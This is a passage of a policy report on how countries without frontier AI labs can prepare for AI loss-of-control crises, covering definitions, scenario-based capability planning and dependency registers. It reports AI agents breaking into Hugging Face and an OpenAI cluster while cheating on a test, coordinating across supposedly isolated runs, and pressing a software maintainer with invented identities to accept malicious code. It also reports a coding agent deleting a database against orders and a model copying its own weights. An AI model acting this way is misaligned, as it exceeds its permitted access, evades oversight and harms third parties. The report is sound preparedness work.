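# Preparing for an AI loss-of-control crisis in countries that host no frontier labs

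## What a loss-of-control crisis is and what a country without a frontier lab can reach

A loss-of-control crisis is an emergency in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside anyone's control and is difficult or impossible to bring back under control. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers or frontier labs, train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. Most of these companies are in the United States and China, but they have customers almost everywhere, and a model that escaped its developer's control could do damage in any country with an internet connection.

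A non-host country is one where no frontier developer has its headquarters. Its government cannot inspect, correct or switch off a failing model at the source, and may learn what is happening only when a foreign company decides to tell it. The government can still decide in advance which services may depend on frontier models, who may order a local data centre to stop a customer's work, and whom to call abroad.

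Lawmakers have so far placed most duties on developers. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires frontier developers to identify, respond to and report incidents, including loss of control, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a risk that developers must assess and reduce. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed these rules and found that officials still lacked a definition they could act on.

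### Definitions and degrees

The most broadly backed definition of loss of control is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was advised by a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Under that definition, people have lost control when nobody controls what at least one general-purpose AI system (a system that can do many kinds of task) is doing, and they could take back control only at extreme cost or not at all. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model doesn't meet this definition, however much harm it does, because the criminal still controls the model. A chatbot that misbehaves until its operator restarts it doesn't meet it either, because the operator can easily regain control.

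*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole response scheme on whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible", which are very different prospects for an emergency planner. It adds that an impossible recovery need not mean extinction, since humanity might survive indefinitely with little say over its own affairs.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss-of-control scenario. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading monitoring, carrying out long plans or copying itself to new machines. It must also have a propensity to use them harmfully, either because somebody directed it to or because its training produced goals its developers did not intend. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so, for instance with access to cloud computing or a power grid. They leave aside the slower process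 in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system resisting.

The European code of practice is worded more loosely and covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Read literally, that would include failures that already happen every week. Stix and colleagues tried to clear up the confusion by reading 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 described an outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control.

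In a deviation, the mildest case, the system does something its operator did not want, causes limited harm, and is easy to stop. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a production database after it was explicitly told to change nothing. They do not count deviation as loss of control.

In bounded loss of control, the damage is great, and containment is difficult and requires sacrifices but is possible. Eight of the 12 concrete scenarios are of this kind. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of the computers behind critical services. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, staff pull machines offline, the system resists removal, and recovery takes a long time. The other four scenarios end in human extinction. They are classed as strict loss of control, in which the harm is maximal and irreversible.

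Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They took the figure from a 2011 American assessment of national risks, which used $1 billion for cyberattacks on data, and adjusted it for inflation. The threshold suits the American economy. In a country with a hundredth of that output, a far less costly incident could halt payments or close hospitals, so a non-host government would have to draw its own line. The scheme is also supposed to measure severity and persistence separately, but Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both because they lacked data. It therefore cannot distinguish a severe failure that ends in an hour from a modest one that nobody can end, and a government with no access to the model has particular reason to fear the second.

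### The events of July 2026

Two events in July 2026 showed that failures less serious than a loss-of-control crisis already affect outsiders. Both involved AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take many steps on a computer without a person directing each one.

Hugging Face runs a platform on which companies and researchers share AI models and data. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, AI agents broke deep into its production systems before the company detected and stopped them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it still did not know whose model the agents were running on.

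On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own. The company had been testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and they had gone to Hugging Face to look for help with the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, which by then had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Staff linked them to the Hugging Face incident on 20 July. One team had noticed some of the same behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not see its significance.

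In late July, Hugging Face published a fuller, 23-page account with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Three outside investigators then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. Two worked for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

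OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded most of the agents' later intrusion into the company's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues state that the removals took out nothing important to their conclusions except where their text notes it. OpenAI released its own technical report on the same day, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed to matters the company had still not disclosed.

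The other event began at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists nineteen unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in ten of 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

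AISI's security staff noticed odd traffic on 28 July and shut down the runs within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but it judged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, thanks to human vigilance. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Noqta (2026). AISI also said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, though the two were still working out its scope.

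On Apollo's scale, both events look like deviations. The operators could end the runs once they knew about them, and the published accounts describe no damage on a national scale. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so its numbers are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. For a non-host country, the delay in identifying the source is more informative than the damage. Ten days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the public naming of its source, and the victim had to contain the attack without knowing where it came from. The British case also shows that an incident can start on the computers of a government that was only testing somebody else's model.

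### How far experts disagree about severe cases

Some experts think human extinction through loss of control is plausible. Others consider catastrophic outcomes implausible because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They give no probability estimate of their own.

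In February 2026 they judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and failed when they met unexpected obstacles. The July events made that part of the assessment out of date, since hundreds of agents kept up a shared effort against real defences for days. The evidence on propensity is less clear. OpenAI attributes the attack largely to agents trying to cheat on a test, which falls short of a settled tendency to resist human control, and AISI could not establish how far its agents were treating the exercise as fictional. Monitoring and attentive people caught both incidents, but at OpenAI the alert came eight days after the break-in.

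Stix and colleagues conclude that society will very probably face a loss-of-control threat at some point, though they too give no numerical probability. They argue that commercial and strategic pressure will push capable AI systems into sensitive settings with wide permissions, where an ordinary malfunction could be enough to start a crisis. This could happen even if the problem of giving AI the right goals were completely solved. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people will keep granting these permissions, because governments and companies could refuse.

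A non-host government can plan without settling this dispute. Emergency preparations would be of little use after an extinction, and deviations rarely call for a national response. A plan could make a difference in a bounded loss of control, which is also the most common case in the concrete scenarios.

### How developers train, store and run a model

A government's options for dealing with a runaway model depend on what the model physically is. Most current models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing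 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Further rounds of training shape the model for particular kinds of work.

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, which record the strength of each connection in the model's neural network. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips in a data centre, and the chips calculate a response to each request. Most customers send their requests over the internet and never hold the file. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall such an open-weight model afterwards.

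A frontier model is slow and expensive to make but can be copied by transferring a file. If a model were running in several data centres, closing one would not stop it from running in the others. If someone had stolen the weights, or the system had copied them elsewhere, responders would need to find every copy and could never be certain they had found them all. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which a model was shown a set of weights presented as its own and, given the opportunity, copied them to new servers. They also report that the models available to them could not reliably complete other steps towards spreading unaided, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks.

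After the July break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and restricted access to it. A developer can do this with copies it holds. Even when copies have spread, responders have an advantage because a model file does nothing until a person or system obtains enough chips to run it.

### Which countries count as non-host

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) classify a country as hosting no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation on a chip. They rely on third parties' published estimates for the number of operations. The threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53 and is ten times the level at which European Union law presumes that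 a model carries systemic risk.

Schwab and colleagues apply the test to the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and Switzerland. All of them must govern models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. They rely mostly on reporting channels set up under other laws and on bodies whose mandates predate general-purpose AI.

France and Canada are boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but on the available estimates neither has crossed the compute threshold. The two governments could therefore intervene directly at the developer if a Mistral or Cohere model failed, but would be no better placed than any other non-host country if the model came from OpenAI. One large training run could change either country's status. Training compute is also only a rough guide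 to danger, because developers can now train smaller models on the outputs of stronger ones, which passes on some of the ability at a fraction of the cost.

The United Kingdom can be classified either as a host of a frontier lab or as a country without one. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's frontier models, has its headquarters in London, but its owner, Alphabet, is American, and Schwab and colleagues place the United Kingdom among their twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer. British authorities have some power over people and offices in London, but much less over an American parent company or over chips in other countries. American developers also trust Britain's AISI enough to let it switch off the safety filters on their models. Few other governments have such an arrangement, so British practice is an uncertain guide to what Chile or Kenya could obtain.

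### Where a non-host country can step in

Someone could stop a crisis at five points between a model's creation and the harm it does: training, the weights, hosting, network access and use. A country without a frontier lab has little influence over the early points but considerable influence over the later ones.

A country without a frontier lab has almost no control over training. After the July events, OpenAI delayed some of its training runs and changed how it prepared its models, but both decisions were the company's to make. A foreign government could ask for such steps but could not order them. Members of the European Union have somewhat more leverage because EU law places duties on the developers of the most capable models. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU in their sample that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. A country would also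 have more leverage if a foreign developer rented chips there for training, because at least the hardware would be under local law.

Whoever stores a model's weights controls them. A non-host country can seize or isolate a copy on its own territory if it knows the copy is there and has the legal power to act, but it has no control over the developer's master copy. No one can withdraw an open-weight model, but any government can download one and study it before an emergency. Defenders can also use these models. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with one on its own machines after commercial models had refused to process the evidence.

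Data centres give a country without a frontier lab its first real opportunity to intervene. Many such countries have large ones, often foreign-owned, and a model running there needs local electricity, buildings and staff. An order to stop a customer's work could end the activity there within minutes if the operator could identify the right customer, but it would not affect copies in other countries.

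A government can usually also have the telecommunications companies it licenses block traffic to or from a particular service, or disconnect a damaged network to protect the rest. Blocking a foreign AI provider would also cut off every hospital or bank that relies on it, and might not stop the intended traffic. OpenAI found that its agents had worked partly through other companies' accounts and public web services, so a filter on OpenAI's own addresses would probably have let much of the agents' traffic through.

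A country without a frontier lab has the most authority over how AI systems are used, and it can exercise that authority long before anything goes wrong. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting each system to the deployment settings, tools and freedom to act without approval that its task requires. A health ministry can apply that rule to hospital software without the developer's help, for example by letting an agent read appointment records but not alter them, and by keeping it away from the controls of medical equipment. Such limits protect against systems that a country has chosen to let in. They would not have helped Hugging Face, which had never deployed the agents that attacked it and had to rely on its own detection and on staff who could shut the agents out before anyone knew where they came from.

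## Choosing scenarios and working out what the state must be able to do

Governments usually decide which emergencies to prepare for by listing risks, scoring each by likelihood and harm, and starting with the highest scores. For loss of control, the likelihood estimate would be little better than a guess, because experts disagree about whether the severe cases can happen. Britain's pandemic planning before 2020 shows that the method can fail even when the estimate is sound.

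### The influenza plan

Between 2014 and 2019, British risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease. In one, pandemic influenza made half the population ill and killed at least 750,000 people. In the other, a new disease other than influenza killed a few hundred people, or 1,000 at most. Officials modelled the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that caused a limited outbreak in 2002 and 2003. Covid-19 is also caused by a coronavirus, and by June 2023 official figures linked it to more than 225,000 deaths in the United Kingdom.

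Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, so planners ranked the risks correctly but their preparations still failed. They assumed that influenza would spread, so they prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead. They also assumed that basic contact tracing would stop a disease like SARS while the outbreak was still small. Neither scenario gave them a reason to build a national system to test, trace and isolate people. When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, written in 2011.

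The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the British method in 2021, advised that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because nobody can estimate it confidently for every risk. It recommended looking at impact and at what the country can do about it, across a range of scenarios for each risk. Hallett agreed, but Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her office lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios. Her objection would carry more weight in a country with a smaller civil service, and any replacement for the old method has to address it.

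Britain has changed its risk planning less than Hallett asked. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, but officials still estimate each risk's likelihood over the next two to five years and write one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. The estimates can be very loose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 National Risk Register puts the likelihood of a national digital outage anywhere from 1% to more than 25%. The 2025 register listed AI only as a chronic risk, meaning a slow, long-term pressure. The technology ministry keeps loss-of-control scenarios in a separate AI risk register, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

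Listing AI among the acute emergencies would give the risk official status, but the state would still have to work out what it must be able to do. Britain had pandemics on its list for years without doing this. The Strategist, an Australian security policy site, has urged Australia to follow China, whose national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks.

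### Sampling scenarios and listing capabilities

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from defence planning that doesn't require planners to judge which scenario is most likely. Planners collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, work out what a government would have to do in each, and give priority to the abilities that help in many scenarios or protect against the worst ones.

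They attribute the influenza plan's failure to the spread of Covid-19 by people without symptoms. That explanation is doubtful, because Hallett's history of past outbreaks also records widespread infection without symptoms in the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. A better argument for their method is Hallett's finding that planners never connected the risk to the skills and systems needed to stop it.

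A careless choice of scenarios can bias this method too. In the 2000s, American officials derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and the list leaned towards terrorism as a result. Mengesha and colleagues try to make such bias visible by declaring in advance how their scenarios will differ. They use four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological attacks and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Each class has three axes with two values each, which gives eight combinations. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively. If several scenarios fit a combination, they choose the more severe ones.

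A capability in this method is a function paired with a target, such as "contain" with "compute". The wording is deliberately narrow so that an official can say whether the government has the capability, for example whether it can stop work on a particular set of chips. "Respond to AI incidents" would be too vague to assess. Mengesha and colleagues drew their functions partly from the phases of ordinary cyber incident response and partly from existing AI emergency plans, and arrived at 65 capabilities.

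### Rating each capability

Raters then assess each capability against each scenario, writing down their reasons before they give a score. They first answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and then give ratings on two scales from 1 to 3.

- Applicable (A): the scenario creates a need for the capability. If it does not, raters leave the other boxes blank.
- Deployable (D): a competent government could put the capability to use in time without having prepared it.
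- Necessary (N): no realistic substitute exists, so the response fails without it.
- Effectiveness (E): from 1, where the outcome is no different from doing nothing, to 3, where the capability changes the course of the crisis on a main objective.
- Externalities (X): the harm done by the government's own action. A score of 1 means only money and effort. A score of 3 means harm that lasts for years after the measure ends, or that falls on people whom the crisis barely threatened.

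Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

The ratings depend on timing, so raters divide each scenario into a series of moments. They look for the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could reach its target. A country without a frontier lab would often fail to meet the last condition, because it cannot give orders to a developer abroad.

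A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. Mengesha and colleagues give formulas for two such rules, each of which counts the scenarios s in which a capability passes a set of tests (∧ means "and"):

No-regret count = |{s : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|

Insurance count = |{s : N ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ S ≥ 2}|

A capability with a high no-regret count helps in many futures without doing severe harm of its own, and one with a high insurance count is irreplaceable in many of the gravest futures. Mengesha and colleagues describe insurance as cover for the worst case alone, but their formula also includes global catastrophes short of extinction. Neither formula uses the "deployable" gate, which is meant to separate the high-ranking capabilities a government must build before a crisis from those it could assemble during one.

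The rules leave out probabilities but still depend on judgement. If every scenario counts equally, a planner who adds three more cyberattack scenarios to the collection gives cyberattacks more weight. The counts rank capabilities by priority but cannot provide a budget, because no box shows what a capability costs to build.

### What the pilot found

The five-person team had time to rate only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative and say they do not hold strongly to them.

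Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright. Under that rule, containing an AI system where it is deployed qualified most often, in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. If the pattern held in a larger study, a government could start with coordination before ministers had agreed how much risk to accept.

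Loss of control looked hardest to improvise a response to. The gap between what the scenarios required and what an unprepared government could provide was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do part of the work. The chart's caption doesn't specify whether these are shares of the required combinations or of all combinations, so the difference between the two classes is more useful than either number. The estimates also assume a generic competent government, so both gaps could be wider in a poorer country or one with no national cyber response team.

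For one loss-of-control scenario, raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities both necessary and at least partly effective. The high count could mean that these crises require nearly all the capabilities at once. It could also reflect the habits of a few raters judging actions that no state has ever taken.

A full study would cross 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, giving 1,820 combinations that each need several judgements from several people. Hammond's objection about staff time applies again here, but countries can divide the work. A scenario library contains published threat models and no secret intelligence, so governments can share one and each focus on checking its own capabilities. The team also tried using language models as raters, but their ratings would need checking against those of human experts before anyone relied on them.

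### A worked example

In an invented country of six million people, the hospitals, banks and tax office use a foreign frontier model, and a foreign cloud company runs a large data centre outside the capital. The government bases its plans on three scenarios.

- In the withdrawal scenario, a foreign developer fears that it is losing control of its model and withdraws it worldwide overnight. Nothing attacks the country, but its services lose a tool they depend on.
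- In the domestic copies scenario, copies of an escaped model run in the country's data centre on chips rented under false names. From there they break into hospital systems at home and abroad.
- In the attack scenario, AI agents operating from abroad disrupt electricity and card payments. At first nobody knows whose model they are running on.

The scenarios differ in whether the model runs on national territory, whether the harm comes from its actions or from losing access to it, and whether anyone knows who developed it. They cover three of the eight possible combinations and leave out, for example, a case where the government itself shuts down the data centre and cuts off hospitals that use it lawfully. All three also begin suddenly, so they would be a poor guide to a slow corruption of public records.

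A small country needs its own severity scale. On the original scale, each of these scenarios would score only 1 even though it is a national crisis, and the insurance count for every capability would be zero. The invented government therefore scores 1 for serious disruption, 2 for a threat to life or to a basic function of the state, and 3 for lasting loss of such a function. It gives the withdrawal a 1 and the other two scenarios a 2.

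In the table, a letter appears where the capability passes that gate, and a dash means that it does not apply.

| Capability | Withdrawal (S1) | Domestic copies (S2) | Attack (S2) | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate ministries and operators | A D, E2 X1 | A N, E2 X1 | A D N, E2 X1 | 3 | 2 |
| Keep essential services running by other means | A N, E3 X1 | A, E2 X1 | A N, E3 X1 | 3 | 1 |
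| Stop a customer's work in a domestic data centre | – | A N, E2 X2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Disconnect power and payment networks from outside systems | – | – | A D N, E3 X3 | 0 | 1 |
| Get technical information from the developer | A, E2 X1 | A, E2 X1 | A, E1 X1 | 2 | 0 |

Stopping a customer's work gets only a 2 for effectiveness because copies may be running in other countries. Information from the developer would help hospitals judge how long a withdrawal will last, but in the attack the developer is unknown at first. Disconnecting the payment network would end the intrusion, but it gets the worst score for externalities because it would also stop people from buying food in regions the attack had not reached.

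Coordination comes first under both rules. It costs little, and the missing D under domestic copies shows that the most urgent part is making sure somebody already has the legal authority to give orders to the data centre. Keeping services running comes next. It ties for first place on the no-regret count but fails the "deployable" gate in all three scenarios, so the government has to start early despite the expense.

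The rules rank the remaining capabilities differently. Information from the developer is third on the no-regret count and last on the insurance count. The power to stop a data-centre customer matters in only one scenario, but in that scenario it has no substitute and nobody could improvise it. This government puts the data-centre power third and information fourth, because it can pass a law by itself but needs a foreign company's agreement to get information.

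Disconnection ranks last because of its side effects, which depend on the other preparations. Mengesha and colleagues ask raters to assume that whatever a capability hands over to is already in place, but the invented government rated disconnection as things stand today, with no working substitute for card payments. If shops could take payments offline, the externalities score might fall to 2 and the no-regret count would rise to 1. With so few scenarios, one changed score can reorder the list, so officials should try changing the ratings they argued over most and check whether the top two places stay the same.

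### The RAND and Centre for Long-Term Resilience plans

Published plans assign most of the tasks to someone other than the government using them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, divides the work into detection, escalation, and containment with mitigation. Somani and colleagues found no agreed warning signs and no clear threshold for setting off an emergency response. They also doubt that firewalls and other ordinary cyber defences would be enough. They assign much of the remedy to developers, who would write escalation procedures, train staff in them and prepare rapid containment measures. Governments would support this with shared definitions, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better tracking of compute.

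RAND followed this in October 2025 with an outline for a loss-of-control response plan, by Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues. Mengesha and colleagues drew on it for their own list of functions, but criticise it for covering one class of threat in depth and omitting the others. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), also published in October 2025, describes four exercises that rehearsed a response by the United States government, which can call on developers under its own law.

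The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published its plan for ministers in September 2025. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon, the plan has four objectives, modelled on British policy for biological threats: anticipation, prevention, preparation and response. CLTR wants emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. It also proposes compulsory reporting of serious incidents and regular readiness tests involving leading AI companies.

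CLTR's starting point suits a country without a frontier lab better than RAND's does. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote CLTR's proposals, told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting that more dangerous models will be in wider use than one would like, and preparing for the consequences. TIME suggested that the approach might spread to other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies, but the emergency powers would be harder to transfer. Shaffer Shane warned that British ministers might pull levers in a crisis and find them attached to nothing. A small country could pass every power he proposes and still be unable to make a company act, if the company had no staff or assets there and did not much need the country's customers.

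The table sorts the main tasks in the July RAND plan and the CLTR plan as they would apply to a country with ordinary legal power over companies and equipment on its own territory. An EU member state could do somewhat more through EU law.

| Task | Proposed by | Feasible for a non-host country? |
|---|---|---|
| Test readiness regularly | CLTR | Alone, with ministries and local operators. Frontier developers would have to agree to join. |
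| Publish a national AI security strategy | CLTR | Alone |
| Require reports of serious incidents | CLTR; Somani and colleagues | Alone for organisations operating in the country; with others for incidents inside foreign developers |
| Restrict access to a model in an emergency | CLTR | Alone within the country, at the cost of cutting off its own users |
| Track compute | Somani and colleagues | Alone for domestic data centres; with others elsewhere |
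| Agree a definition and criteria for detection | Somani and colleagues | With others, after adopting a national version |
| Obtain information about threats from frontier AI | CLTR | With others, by agreement with developers or better-informed governments |
| Protect whistleblowers at AI developers | Somani and colleagues | With others. A country can open a channel but cannot stop a dismissal abroad. |
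| Research containment methods | Somani and colleagues | With others, using open-weight models |
| Direct a developer's actions in a crisis | CLTR | Not at all for a developer with no local presence |
| Write and rehearse the developer's escalation procedures | Somani and colleagues | Not at all |
| Build containment measures into the developer's systems | Somani and colleagues | Not at all |

The tasks in the last three rows would do most to stop a runaway model at its source. The other tasks mostly limit the damage. Anyone who thinks a response is worthwhile only if it ends the crisis will conclude that preparing is a waste of time for a country without frontier labs.

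### Whether a partial set is worth having

Mengesha and colleagues come close to that conclusion. They found that up to 12 of 13 capabilities were indispensable in a single scenario, and they warn that a state with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". That warning applies to any country without a frontier lab, because it will always lack some of the capabilities.

Their ratings don't support such a broad claim. Raters counted a capability as necessary if the response would fail without it, and they assumed that the measures following it were in place, so they were in effect removing one piece at a time from a working response. Nobody compared a government that had four or seven capabilities with one that had none. A response can also save lives even if it fails to stop the model. The hospitals in the invented country need paper records and spare staff during the withdrawal whether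 or not the developer regains control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly distinguishes response, which means containing and neutralising the threat, from resilience, which means infrastructure and institutions that reduce the harm.

The warning is right about capabilities that work only in sequence. The state can stop the domestic copies only if someone notices unusual activity, the data centre identifies the customer, an official has the power to order a shutdown, and staff are on duty to carry it out. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A government with little money should therefore complete one such sequence before it starts another. A half-built detection programme and a half-drafted shutdown law could together be worth less than a finished plan for keeping pharmacies open.

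History gives some support to building even modest arrangements early. Chatham House, a British policy institute, found that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones, and that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded partly because the agencies and laws were already in place. Britain had a pandemic strategy before Covid-19, but it was little help because officials had built it for one disease and could not adapt it. The invented government can guard against that by checking each preparation against all three scenarios. A list of duty officers at hospitals, banks and the power company would be useful in all three, including the attack, when officials would not yet know whose model they were dealing with.

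## Finding what depends on foreign AI and preparing fallbacks

Something close to the invented country's withdrawal scenario happened in June 2026. The United States government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. By 13 June the company had cut off every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It did so because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026).

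No model had escaped, but any foreign hospital that relied on one of the two models had to manage without it for about 18 days. A government must know that a service depends on AI or cloud computing before it can prepare a fallback, meaning a tested way to keep the service running without it.

### Building a dependency register

A dependency register lists a country's essential services and what each one needs from outside to keep running. Officials should start from the services, because a ministry may not know that it uses AI. A small country might begin with 20 entries, such as emergency calls, hospital records, card payments and electricity control.

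They then trace each service through the layers beneath it:

- the AI model, and the company that runs it
- the cloud region, which is the group of data centres where the work takes place
- the identity service, which checks who is logging in
- the chips, including who supplies spares
- the cables that carry the traffic.

The register lists the company that provides each layer and the country whose laws that company must obey. The identity service, which staff use to log in, is easy to overlook. If a foreign company runs it and the service becomes unavailable, staff can be locked out of a local system that still works.

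Each entry also records who can switch the service off, how long it can be down before serious harm begins (its tolerance), and what would replace it. Usually, more than one party can have a service switched off. In June, for example, Anthropic disabled the models on the orders of the American government.

### Indirect dependence

A hospital may buy rota software from a local company that sends its requests to a foreign model through a reseller. The hospital has no contract with the model's developer and may never have heard of it, but its rota software stops working if the model goes offline. Officials therefore have to ask each supplier what it depends on, then ask the companies it names, and continue until they reach whoever runs the model.

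Contracts alone will not show the whole chain of suppliers. In 2025, South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon hired two companies to move batteries out of its computer rooms. Financial News' *BAI* (2026), a report on the state audit of the fire that followed, describes how one of the two passed its share of the work to a third company, which gave much of it to two unregistered firms. Korean law generally forbids subcontracting electrical work. The centre had received notice that outside personnel were coming but did not check who they were.

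Software suppliers can also hide a dependence on foreign AI. Monitoring a program's network traffic may show only that it contacts the supplier's server, which then contacts the model. The June suspension can help identify hidden dependences, since any service that failed or slowed between 13 June and 1 July may have relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5, directly or through a supplier. It would not reveal dependence on other developers' models.

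A service can also be disrupted by a failure at an organisation that isn't one of its suppliers. When a faulty security update crashed computers worldwide in July 2024, some American hospitals were affected because local emergency call centres were down, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024). *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to argue that nobody can foresee every way failures interact in complex, tightly linked systems, and that adding AI agents will make this worse. If this is right, no register will be complete, and essential services need some fallback even where officials have found no foreign AI.

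### Three kinds of service failure

An AI service can disappear, keep running when nobody can trust it, or become so dangerous that the government has to cut it off. A fallback that works for one of these failures may be useless for another.

When a service disappears, its users notice almost immediately. The fallback has to start quickly and last long enough, but staff can usually still rely on the service's existing records.

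A service that keeps running but gives wrong answers may go unnoticed for days. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes a "soft kill switch", in which a provider slows its service, quietly makes a model less accurate or substitutes an older version. The paper presents this as a possible future risk to military customers. In a loss-of-control crisis, the model itself could generate the false answers. The fallback then needs an independent check on the service's output and a copy of the records from before the errors began, since the latest backup may already contain them.

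Cutting off a working service means accepting an outage, and even the American government has found this slow to do. In February 2026, President Donald Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. CBS News later obtained a Pentagon memo that gave contractors 180 days and made one official responsible for all exemptions. The Pentagon could wait because the dispute was about how the military could use the models. A health ministry that discovered a runaway agent in its hospitals might have only hours to act, so it would need to know beforehand which systems could run without the agent.

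### What three large outages show

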